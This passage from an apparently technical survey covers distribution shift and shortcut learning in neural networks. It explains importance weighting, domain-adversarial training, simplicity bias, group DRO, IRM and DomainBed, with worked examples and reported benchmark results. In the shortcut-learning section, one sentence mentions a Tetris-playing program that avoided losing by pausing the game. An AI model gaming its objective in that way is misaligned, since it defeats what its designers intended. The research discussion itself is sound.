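| Identical | Adults | Adults, but older on average | Equals the test loss |
| Training wider | All ages | Adults | Equals the test loss |
| Test wider | Adults | All ages | Too low |
| Partial overlap | Adults | Everyone under 30 | Too low |

The proof for the last two rows splits the true risk $R(f)$ into the part inside the training support $S_{\text{train}}$ and the part outside it. The first part is exactly the weighted loss $J(f)$:

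$$R(f) = J(f) + \int_{(x,y)\,\notin\, S_{\text{train}}} \ell(f(x),y)\,p_{\text{test}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy \;>\; J(f)$$

Cross-entropy is always positive, so the second part is too, and the weighted loss understates the risk of every classifier. This may be harmless, because if the weighted loss were exactly half the true risk for every classifier, the classifier with the lowest true risk would still have the lowest weighted loss.

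Whether inputs missing from the training data do harm depends on what they are like. In one example, the task is to predict a point's colour from its position on a two-by-two grid of coloured squares. The training points come from the left-hand squares, red above and blue below, and the test points come from all four. In one version, the right-hand squares have the same colours as their left-hand neighbours. In the other, the colours are swapped. Each left-hand square holds half of the training data and a quarter of the test data, so the correct weight is ½ for every training point in both versions, and the weighted loss is identical. A classifier that extends the horizontal boundary to the right gets every test point right in the first version and half of them wrong in the second.

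Generalised importance weighting, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, adds the missing part back. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the test distribution that lies inside the training support, and let $w$ be the density ratio for that share. The method minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w\,\ell] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}[\ell]$$

It estimates this from a small labelled sample of the test distribution. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a single set of points, sorts the sample into images that resemble the training data and images that don't. The method uses the first group to guide dynamic weighting and adds the second directly to the training set.

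The paper tried this on three tasks. In the first, networks learned to tell odd from even digits using only 0 to 3, and were tested on all ten digits. In the second, they learned to read red digits and were tested on red, green and blue ones. In the third, they learned to sort images into the 20 groups of CIFAR-100 classes. They trained on two classes from each group, such as aquarium fish and flatfish, and the test added the other three, such as sharks. The table gives the accuracies.

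| Training method | Odd or even | Coloured digits | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sample only | 78.9% | 31.2% | 28.6% |
| Training data, then test sample | 88.3% | 80.4% | 42.8% |
| Dynamic weighting | 80.5% | 39.5% | 55.8% |
| Generalised weighting | 95.2% | 93.9% | 59.7% |

On the coloured digits, dynamic weighting scored almost exactly 40%, which is what a network would get by reading the third of the digits that were red and guessing the rest. Fang and colleagues found a likely reason in the networks' first layers. Most methods had produced networks that relied mainly on the image's red channel, where a pure green digit on black is invisible. The network trained with generalised weighting used all three channels.

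Much of the gain comes simply from training on labelled test examples, since training on the original data and then on the test sample already reached 80.4%. The further gain is still large, and the sample had only 20 images for the odd-or-even task, though it had 1,000 for the 20 groups. The sample must come from exactly the test distribution and can't be very small. A hospital could meet these conditions by labelling some X-rays of infants.

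### Matching the features instead

The other classical route leaves the examples alone and changes the features, so that training and test inputs look alike to the last layer. Its justification is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues developed from 2006 onwards. For any classifier $h$ that the model can express,

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}}(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(h) + D + C$$

Here $C$ is the lowest total of training and test error that a single classifier can achieve, and $h^*$ is the classifier that achieves it. $D$ measures how different the training and test inputs are. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on test inputs.

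On test inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $D$ more often on test inputs than on training inputs, and on training inputs they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the terms gives the bound.

The training error needs only training labels, and $D$ needs no labels, so the bound suggests keeping the first low while reducing the second. Ganin and colleagues did this in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2016). They attached a second classifier to the network's features $\varphi(x)$ and trained it to tell training inputs from test inputs. This is the same kind of classifier that Bickel and colleagues used to estimate importance weights, but here its success counts against the features. At each step, the feature layers change in the direction that makes the second classifier worse, while they also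 keep the ordinary loss low:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,W}\ \big(L_{\text{label}} - \mu\,L_{\text{domain}}\big)$$

The number $\mu$ sets the balance between the two aims. If training succeeds, the second classifier is reduced to guessing.

$C$ is the difficulty, because nobody can measure it without test labels and it can rise when the features change. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives an example in which it rises to its maximum. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. The test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every input correctly, so $C$ starts at zero.

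Now let the feature be $x+1$ for the training inputs and $x-1$ for the test inputs. Both sets of feature values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly and $D$ is zero. But the positive inputs are in the upper half of that range in the training set and in the lower half in the test set. A classifier that uses this feature and gets every training input right gets every test input wrong, and $C$ has risen from 0 to 1.

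A change in class frequencies causes problems even without such a reversal. In the flu example, 5% of patients had pneumonia in summer and 20% in winter. If the features have the same distribution in both seasons, the network must diagnose pneumonia equally often in both. Its summer and winter error rates then add up to at least 15%, however good the features are.

Experiments by Fang and colleagues show such a decline. On the odd-or-even task, domain-adversarial training scored 87.2%. Its score fell to 73.2% when they cut the training examples of odd digits to a tenth, and to 49.3%, about the same as guessing, when they cut them to a hundredth. Generalised weighting still scored 91.5%. The task was hard for a matching method because there were so few images from the test distribution, and on the 20 groups domain-adversarial training scored 58.1%, slightly better than dynamic weighting.

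*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) directly compares both routes. It extends dynamic weighting to data without labels on individual examples. The method receives two sets of examples and only the share of positives in each, say 80% and 20%. It also needs two small sets of the same kind from the test distribution, with 50 to 150 examples each.

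Across seven tests, weighting changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.9 percentage points compared with the same method without weights, with an average gain of 0.7 points. The average gain over a version that matched features was about the same. The largest improvement came on handwritten digits with a changed label rule, where weighting reached 72.1%, but a network trained only on the small sets of test data reached 73.3%. The paper presents the results as evidence that the weights are effective, but they are also evidence that the effect is small once a method has some weakly labelled test data to train on.

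### Flexible models that fail anyway

According to classical theory, sufficiently flexible models don't need importance weights, and in the cat-and-dog experiments the weights made little difference in the end. But deep networks still lose accuracy at new hospitals and on photographs from new camera traps.

The theory assumes unlimited data and doesn't guarantee that only the true rule fits a finite training set. A network that uses the red channel and one that uses overall brightness can both classify every red digit correctly, with a training loss near zero. Multiplying each digit's loss by a positive weight leaves the training loss near zero for both, but only the network that uses brightness can classify green digits. The loss weights therefore can't explain which network training produces. The explanation has to come from how training selects one function among the many that fit.

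## Shortcut learning as an explanation, from 2020

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues argued that the function training selects for a deep network is often a shortcut, and that this explains many failures researchers had studied separately.

### One cause for many failures

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" includes the examples of the cow on the beach and the pneumonia network that could identify hospitals, and others that don't involve images. The language model BERT did better than chance at picking the correct line of argument by spotting the word "not". A program meant to play Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, trained on past decisions, favoured men, and removing applicants' names didn't help because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

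*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in networks that learn to drive by imitating people. A driver's action is nearly always the same as it was a moment earlier, so a network can get a low training loss by copying the previous action. A car controlled this way stops at a red light and stays there when the light turns green.

In each case an easy cue worked well in training but poorly later. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to an anecdote about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. They also list earlier names for the problem, including dataset bias, the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language) and learning under covariate shift.

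Covariate shift is an odd item on that list because it is a change in the data, whereas a shortcut is a rule the network learned before the change. A straight line fitted to a curve can also fail under covariate shift without using any unintended feature. The two ideas are connected, but showing how requires a calculation.

### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same pattern. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance.

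They sort the possible decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before:

| Set | Where its rules work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | Possibly nowhere | "Star" if any pixel is white |
| Training solutions | Training images | A memorised list of the training images |
| Matched-test solutions | New images from the same source too | Position, or the number of white pixels |
| Intended solutions | Shifted images too | Shape |

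A matched test set can expose the memorised list, but it can't show whether a network relies on position or shape. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction between overfitting and shortcuts in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*. Engineers can measure overfitting with such a test set, but whether a shortcut is harmful depends on all the data the network might ever receive. Dagaev and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with their class. It classified 99.9% of new coloured digits correctly, but only 38.4% of ordinary ones.

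A network's design also affects which rule it learns. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, so it had a separate weight for every pixel. It could find the position by adding up the white pixels in two corners and subtracting those in the other two. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this would have prevented it from taking the shortcut.

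They also argue that networks generalise widely, but not in the ways people want. Networks confidently labelled one of the meaningless patterns from Nguyen and colleagues' experiments as a guitar, and they label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. In both cases, the network applies a cue it learned in training to a very different image, which people would label differently.

### How a matched test picks the wrong rule

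In the earlier example of 500 cows and 500 camels, 95% of the animals stood on their usual background. Suppose a team must choose between a rule that uses only the background and one that uses only the animal's shape. The shape rule is right 92% of the time on any background, with errors on animals that are far away or partly hidden.

| Test set | On usual background | Background rule | Shape rule |
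|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Background independent of animal | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| Background reversed | 5% | 5% | 92% |

The background rule scores three percentage points higher on the matched test, so more matched test data makes the wrong rule look like a safer choice. The lead is about 2.7 standard errors with 1,000 test photographs and about 8.6 with 10,000.

Combining the rules doesn't help either. The odds that the background rule is right are 19 to 1, compared with 11.5 to 1 for the shape rule. If their errors are unrelated, the background rule is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree, so the most accurate combination on matched data always follows the background rule. Any method that maximises matched accuracy would do the same, whether or not it uses a deep network.

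D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call shortcut learning a structural failure. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, and the most accurate classifier on that data would then have to use the ink. But the marks would be missing when the network was used to help with a diagnosis.

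### From covariate shift to concept shift

The connection to covariate shift comes from what a feature discards. Let $z=\varphi(x)$ be a feature of image $x$, such as whether the background is grass. Many images share the same value of $z$, and the probability of a label given $z$ is an average over all of them:

$$p(y\mid z)=\frac{\int_{\varphi(x)=z} p(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx}{\int_{\varphi(x)=z} p(x)\,dx}$$

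Covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y\mid x)$. Because $p(x)$ sets the weights in this average, covariate shift in the image can cause concept shift in a feature. In the earlier example, cows made up 475 of the 500 grass photographs in training but only 250 of 500 once half of each species stood on each background, so the probability of a cow given grass fell from 0.95 to 0.5.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) use this formula in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* to show that the covariate-shift assumption can hold for the inputs but fail for a network's features. They say that only invertible features, which lose no information, are safe in general. But a feature can safely discard information if all the images that share its value have the same label probabilities. For example, a feature that identified the animal perfectly and discarded the background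 would meet this condition.

Half of the photographs show grass both before and after the shift, so importance weights computed only from the background would all be 1, as with the features that didn't distinguish night from day. Weights computed from the whole photograph would be 10 for camels on grass and about 0.53 for cows on grass, which would give the two groups equal total weight. The classical correction can therefore remove this correlation in principle, but only if the weights are based on features that distinguish cows from camels.

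In a more extreme case, the correction is impossible. Johansson and colleagues show this with points in a square, but the same example works with animals. In training, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and in use the backgrounds are swapped. "Grass means cow" and "cow shape means cow" both fit the training labels perfectly, but in use one rule will always be right and the other always wrong. An engineer with unlabelled photographs from use can see that the combinations have changed, but can't tell which feature determines the label.

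### Simplicity bias

When several rules fit the data, one explanation for which rule a network learns is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn the simplest predictive feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of the negative ones, but four are needed if the two classes alternate in five bands.

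In one experiment, they joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. They trained four standard networks, including ResNet-50, and then shuffled one half among the test images. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on the networks' scores, while shuffling the digits destroyed any relation between the scores and the labels. Another copy of one of these networks reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn.

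Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones predict better. Shah and colleagues also built a dataset with one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many complex features that always predicted it. Networks trained without the simple feature got every test example right. Networks trained with it scored about 95% and didn't use the complex features at all, even after a search over training settings such as the learning rate. In the cow example, using the background gave higher accuracy on matched data, but here using the simple feature lowered it.

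Shah and colleagues' result also limits what the maximum-margin theory can explain. In their data, a boundary with a large margin would use the complex features as well as the simple one. They prove that a network with one hidden layer instead puts nearly all its weight on the simple feature after a small number of steps, even if that feature has a much smaller margin.

They only conjecture that such extreme behaviour occurs beyond the datasets they built. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that earlier studies used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They give a definition and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

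Simplicity depends on how the network receives its input. Wen and colleagues used two curves, $1.5x^4+2x$ and $1.5x^5+2x$, which differ by at most 0.12 between 0 and 1 but by 24 at $x=2$. They trained networks on noisy points from the fifth-power curve between 0 and 1, and tested them between 1 and 2. When they gave the network $x^4$ as an extra input, its typical error was 0.26 against the fourth-power curve and 9.1 against the curve that had produced the labels. When they gave it $x^5$ instead, it followed the fifth-power curve with an error of 0.24. The extra input adds no information, since it can be computed from $x$, but it makes one of the curves a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network learned that curve.

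### Geometric and statistical skews

In other cases, the shortcut is no simpler than the intended rule and less reliable. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks where the shape always gives the right answer and a linear boundary is enough to use it, while the background is right only most of the time. Networks still rely on the background, and the paper finds two reasons.

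A linear classifier can illustrate the first. Let $s$ be how cow-like the animal's shape is, positive for cows and negative for camels, and let $g$ be $+1$ on grass and $-1$ on sand. The classifier's score is $us+vg$, and a positive score means "cow". The maximum-margin boundary is the one with the smallest weights that give every training cow a score of at least $1$ and every training camel a score of at most $-1$.

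Suppose that the least cow-like of the 475 cows on grass has $s=0.2$. The least cow-like of the 25 cows on sand has $s=1$, because such a small group is less likely to include a really difficult case. The camels mirror the cows. The conditions are then

$$0.2u+v\ge 1,\qquad u-v\ge 1$$

Using shape alone requires $u=5$. Using both features requires only $u=1.67$ and $v=0.67$, a shorter weight vector (length 1.8), so the maximum-margin classifier uses the background as well as shape. It classifies every training animal correctly, but on the unusual background it misclassifies any animal whose shape score is between $-0.4$ and $0.4$. Shape alone would have classified all of these correctly.

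Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. It arises because fitting more examples takes larger weights, which they observed on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They suspect that larger samples contain harder examples, but they don't prove it. If $r$ is the weight length needed to fit the minority by shape, divided by the length needed to fit everyone by shape, they show that

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; v\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

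In the example, $r=0.2$, and the bounds show only that $v$ is between 0.11 and 4. The bounds are more informative when $r$ is close to 0 or 1. At $r=0.04$, $v$ is at least 0.6, so moving an animal to the other background lowers its score by at least 1.2, and an animal with a score of 1 would be misclassified. At $r=0.9$, $v$ is at most 0.11. The same argument may apply to deep networks. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to CIFAR-10 images whose colour was correlated with the class only during training, and a ResNet's accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more at test time.

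The second reason, a statistical skew, applies even if the shapes are equally clear in both groups. Let $s$ be 1 for every cow and $-1$ for every camel, and let $p$ be the share of animals on their usual background. With the exponential loss used earlier,

$$L=e^{-u}\left(p\,e^{-v}+(1-p)\,e^{v}\right)$$

For any $u$, the best background weight is $v=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.47 when $p=0.95$ and zero when $p=0.5$. The shape weight $u$ keeps growing, so the background eventually stops mattering, but $u$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a step size of 1 and $p=0.95$, $u$ takes several million steps to reach ten times $v$.

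To isolate this effect in deep networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the first group until it was ten times as large as the second. The duplicates added no new images, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue.

Duplicating an image ten times is equivalent to giving it a weight of 10, so the slow fading here is the same as the fading of importance weights in Byrd and Lipton's cat-and-dog experiments. Weights can therefore cancel a statistical skew, but after long training they can't cancel a geometric one, because they don't change which examples lie nearest the boundary.

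### Identical training, different shortcuts

D'Amour and colleagues show that networks trained in the same way often have different faults, so shortcuts do not come only from a conflict between matched accuracy and the intended rule. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different classifiers that do equally well on matched data, just as a system of equations with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions.

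They tested this on systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and patient records. They kept the training data and the model the same and varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights. The resulting networks were about equally accurate on test data that resembled the training data. They then ran stress tests, which measure accuracy on particular groups of people, on shifted data, or on inputs with one deliberate change. In every application they found networks that scored differently on these tests, and some networks from the same procedure had learned different shortcuts.

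D'Amour and colleagues' results are compatible with simplicity bias, although that bias would seem to lead every network to the same feature. Shah and colleagues found that networks of different designs all used the simplest feature, but they had built their data so that one feature was much simpler than the rest. In ordinary photographs, several cues may be about equally easy to learn, and the random starting point could then determine which one the network uses. Nobody has shown that this explains D'Amour and colleagues' results. In practice, a team that retrains a network on the same data can't assume that the new copy will have the same faults as the old one.

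### One description, several mechanisms

Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that these failures have no single mechanism, even in the simplest tasks, and that one remedy may not work for all of them. Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the combined influence of architecture, training data, loss and optimiser. "Shortcut learning" is therefore better understood as a shared description of failures that can arise in several ways than as a single cause.

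A more recent attempt at a unified theory is Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, which claims that a spurious correlation and an imbalance between groups can do the same damage to worst-group accuracy. If $\alpha$ is the difference between the shares of cows and camels that stand on grass, the equivalent imbalance for equally common classes is

$$r\approx\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

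For the cows and camels, $\alpha=0.95-0.05=0.9$ and $r=19$. But 19 is the ratio of 475 cows on grass to 25 camels on grass, so the formula here restates the proportions in the data without predicting anything about a network. The proof of the broader theorem also has a gap, because it uses Fano's inequality as an upper bound on the error when it gives a lower bound. The experiments don't make up for this, since Mehta reports a 3.7-point difference in worst-group accuracy between a pair of datasets about hair colour and income, but the gap is 24 points in the same paper's results for ordinary training.

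Salaudeen and colleagues' 2025 proof is more useful, because it gives conditions under which a shifted test can reveal a shortcut at all.

### Who decides what is intended

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the task had been to separate large shapes from small ones, counting white pixels would have been the right rule and recognising stars would have been the shortcut. In medicine, the aim may not be to copy human judgement, because doctors may want a network that notices things they miss. Since no algorithm can handle every shift, whether a rule is a shortcut depends on which shifts someone cares about.

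There is also a risk of circularity. Wen and colleagues define a shortcut $\theta_s$ by comparing its losses with those of the intended solution $\theta^*$:

$$L_{\text{in}}(\theta_s)\approx L_{\text{in}}(\theta^*),\qquad L_{\text{out}}(\theta_s)\gg L_{\text{out}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $L_{\text{in}}$ is the loss on data like the training data and $L_{\text{out}}$ is the loss on shifted data. By this definition, a network has learned a shortcut if it does well on the first and much worse than it could on the second, whatever features it uses. Saying that it failed *because* of a shortcut therefore adds nothing. The explanation becomes informative once someone names the feature and shows that changing it alone changes the output, as Shah and colleagues did by shuffling the digits.

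### When the background is good evidence

Geirhos and colleagues note that people also use context and recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, although their recognition suffers much less than that of networks when those surroundings are missing. Wen and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who has just disappeared behind a parked car. A driver should remember seeing the pedestrian, even though a network can misuse information from earlier moments to copy its last action. And if a farmer's cameras will always photograph the same fields, the background rule will make fewer mistakes than the shape rule, five per hundred animals rather than eight.

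Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) argue in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* that ordinary training can cope better with changes in simple features than with changes in complex ones. They assume that the correct output is the sum of two parts, one that depends on a simple feature and one that depends on a complex feature. Training learns the simple part more accurately, so a shift in the simple feature has less error to magnify.

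In the cow example, camels on grass become ten times as common when the background becomes independent of the animal, while the mix of animals stays the same. Suppose the network's squared error is 0.02 on the training distribution, of which 0.001 comes from the background part. The usual bound multiplies the whole error by 10, which gives 0.2. Simchowitz and colleagues' bound multiplies only the background part by 10 and then doubles the total:

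$$2\,(10\times 0.001+1\times 0.02)=0.06$$

They also found, in artificial tasks, image benchmarks and imitation learning, that networks were consistently more resilient to shifts in simpler features. Shah and colleagues' apparently opposite result came from different conditions. The bound requires every combination of features in use to have appeared in training. It doesn't apply to the images that joined digits and photographs, because no zero appeared with a truck. A simple cue is therefore most dangerous when the training data contain few or no examples that contradict it.

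### Failures that need no shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues count errors on noisy and blurred images as shortcut failures. This may be partly right, because networks rely heavily on texture, and blur removes texture before it removes an object's outline. But blur also destroys information that any rule might depend on, and a network trained without blurred edges may fail to recognise them even if it uses edges as intended.

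Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its class, and made the line brighter in the test images to imitate a camera fault. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27%, although the line had never predicted the class. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can perform worse on some groups than others even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group is harder for the network to learn.

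But shortcuts are easy to miss. In another of Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments, most of the cat and dog photographs had a blue tint and the rest a green one, with no connection between tint and species. A ResNet's accuracy fell by about 20% or more when all the test photographs were green. Because the tint was unrelated to species, a shortcut seemed to be ruled out, but the researchers found a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which people can't see. Whether a shortcut caused the failure affects what a team should do next. If blur itself is the problem, adding blurred photographs to the training set may be enough, but a network that relies on grass needs to be trained on photographs of cows on sand.

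## Training methods against shortcuts, from 2019

Photographs of cows on sand may be scarce. A team with only a few can give them more weight, provided that someone has recorded the background of every training image. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, set the weight of an example with label $y$ and background $b$ to

$$w(y,b)=\frac{P(y)\,P(b)}{P(y,b)}$$

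The numerator is how common the combination would be if animal and background were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the training data. For the cows and camels, the weights are again $0.25/0.475\approx0.53$ for each of the 950 animals on their usual ground and $0.25/0.025=10$ for each of the other 50.

The effective sample size falls sharply:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{950\times0.526^2+50\times10^2}\approx190$$

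Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the network's features towards the same distribution on both backgrounds. The penalty must also be computed with the weights, because most animals on grass in the unweighted data are cows. Features with the same distribution on grass and on sand could not separate cows from camels well in that data.

These weights can also fade during long training, like any others.

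### Minimising the worst group's loss

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst-served group. Their method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$, such as cows on sand. In the earlier example, the background rule had an error of 5% on average but 100% on its worst groups, while the shape rule had an error of 8% on every group. Minimising the maximum error over groups, rather than the average error, therefore selects the shape rule.

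Group DRO keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and uses them to update the network. With a convex loss, some fixed set of weights would give the same solution. This can fail for deep networks, whose losses are non-convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points where group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0. Group DRO finds a compromise with a moderate loss on both points, which doesn't minimize the weighted average loss for any fixed weights.

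To test the method, they built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. They put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. They then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives test accuracies, with the average weighted to match the training proportions.

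| Training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One epoch | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

With standard training, both networks classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. When every group's training loss is close to zero, the highest group loss is too, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

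An L2 penalty 10,000 times the usual strength stopped the Waterbirds networks from fitting all their training data. With this penalty, ERM had a training accuracy of only 35.7% on the small group, while group DRO had 97.5% on its worst group. Strong regularisation is therefore part of the group DRO method, and using it without group DRO reduced accuracy on the small group.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. With the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

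Much of the gain doesn't require minimizing the worst group's loss. With the penalty and stopping time tuned for each method, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for sampling all four groups equally often, and 91.4% for group DRO. But on a task of judging whether two sentences contradict each other, equal sampling scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

Tuning also used group labels, along with an unusually helpful validation set. The researchers had pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves, so they could put half of each kind on land and half on water in that set. A random fifth of the original data would have contained only about 14 waterbirds on land, and one mistake would have changed that group's accuracy by seven percentage points. The researchers warn that tuning on a random sample like this would be harder and noisier.

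Group DRO can work with inexact group labels. In another CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ERM. But someone had to suspect an attribute close to the real shortcut. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that for at least one choice of omitted group, either ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group.

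### Environments instead of groups

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM, a method that needs training data from separate environments, such as countries, hospitals or years, but doesn't need labels for the background. It assumes that the shortcut is more reliable in some environments than in others. In the paper's example, 80% of cows stand on green pasture in one environment and 90% in another. This information is lost if the data have already been shuffled together.

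IRM looks for features $\varphi$ on which one last layer $W$ is the best possible in every environment $e$ at once:

$$\min_{\varphi,W}\ \sum_e R_e(W\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad W\in\arg\min_{W'}R_e(W'\varphi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Grass fails this condition, because the best estimate of the probability of a cow given grass differs between the environments. An animal's shape can pass it. Solving the problem exactly would mean refitting the last layer at every step, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty:

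$$\min_f\ \sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The derivative shows whether scaling all the scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. Suppose that the two environments are equally large, that the background is as reliable for camels as for cows, and that a classifier uses only the background, with 85% confidence. In the first environment it is right 80% of the time, so it is overconfident and the derivative is $+0.087$. In the second it is right 90% of the time and the derivative is $-0.087$. These cancel in the pooled data, so rescaling the scores would not reduce ERM's loss. IRM squares each derivative before adding them, so both increase its penalty.

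If the background were equally reliable in both environments, both derivatives would be zero and IRM could not distinguish grass from shape. Two random halves of one data set therefore don't work as environments. The paper's guarantee also covers only linear models, and the number of environments it requires grows with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and features that keep 50 dimensions, it requires about 52. The authors call this number pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a version of the guarantee for nonlinear networks.

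One of those experiments used red and green handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped, so perfect digit recognition would give 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. ERM scored 17.1% on the test and IRM 66.9%. A network given the digits in greyscale scored 73.0%.

Later results for IRM vary with the dataset. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) tested it on a version of Waterbirds divided into environments. It reached 84.4% accuracy on the worst group, close to group DRO's 86.0%. On the hardest version of Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures with changing backgrounds, it reached 35.2%, well below ERM's 54.9%.

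### DomainBed and the choice of model

By 2020 there were many methods for generalising to new environments, but researchers had tested them on different data sets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, with seven data sets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing a model. Carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation (ERM) matched or beat the best results on every data set.

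DomainBed gives each method the same kind of random search over settings, so a new method can't win just because its inventors tuned it more. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the published code and seeds did not reproduce the search settings behind the published results. Much of the apparent progress disappeared under equal conditions. This is weaker evidence that training can't remove shortcuts, because Salaudeen and colleagues later argued that most benchmarks of this kind would not penalise a model for using one.

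Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. With the coloured digits, for example, the natural way to choose IRM's $\lambda$ is to hold out part of each training environment. In that held-out data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average and digit shape at most 75%, so this test favours the setting that relies most on colour. Holding out one whole environment doesn't help, because colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments. Labelled data from the test environment would rank the settings correctly, but a team with such data already knows a lot about the shift.

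Researchers still disagree about how much knowledge of the shift it is fair to use in tuning. Sagawa and colleagues tuned on worst-group accuracy. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, consider it unrealistic to know the shift in advance, and tune only on data like the training data. Later comparisons show that how a method is tuned can matter more than which training method is used.

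### Retraining only the last layer

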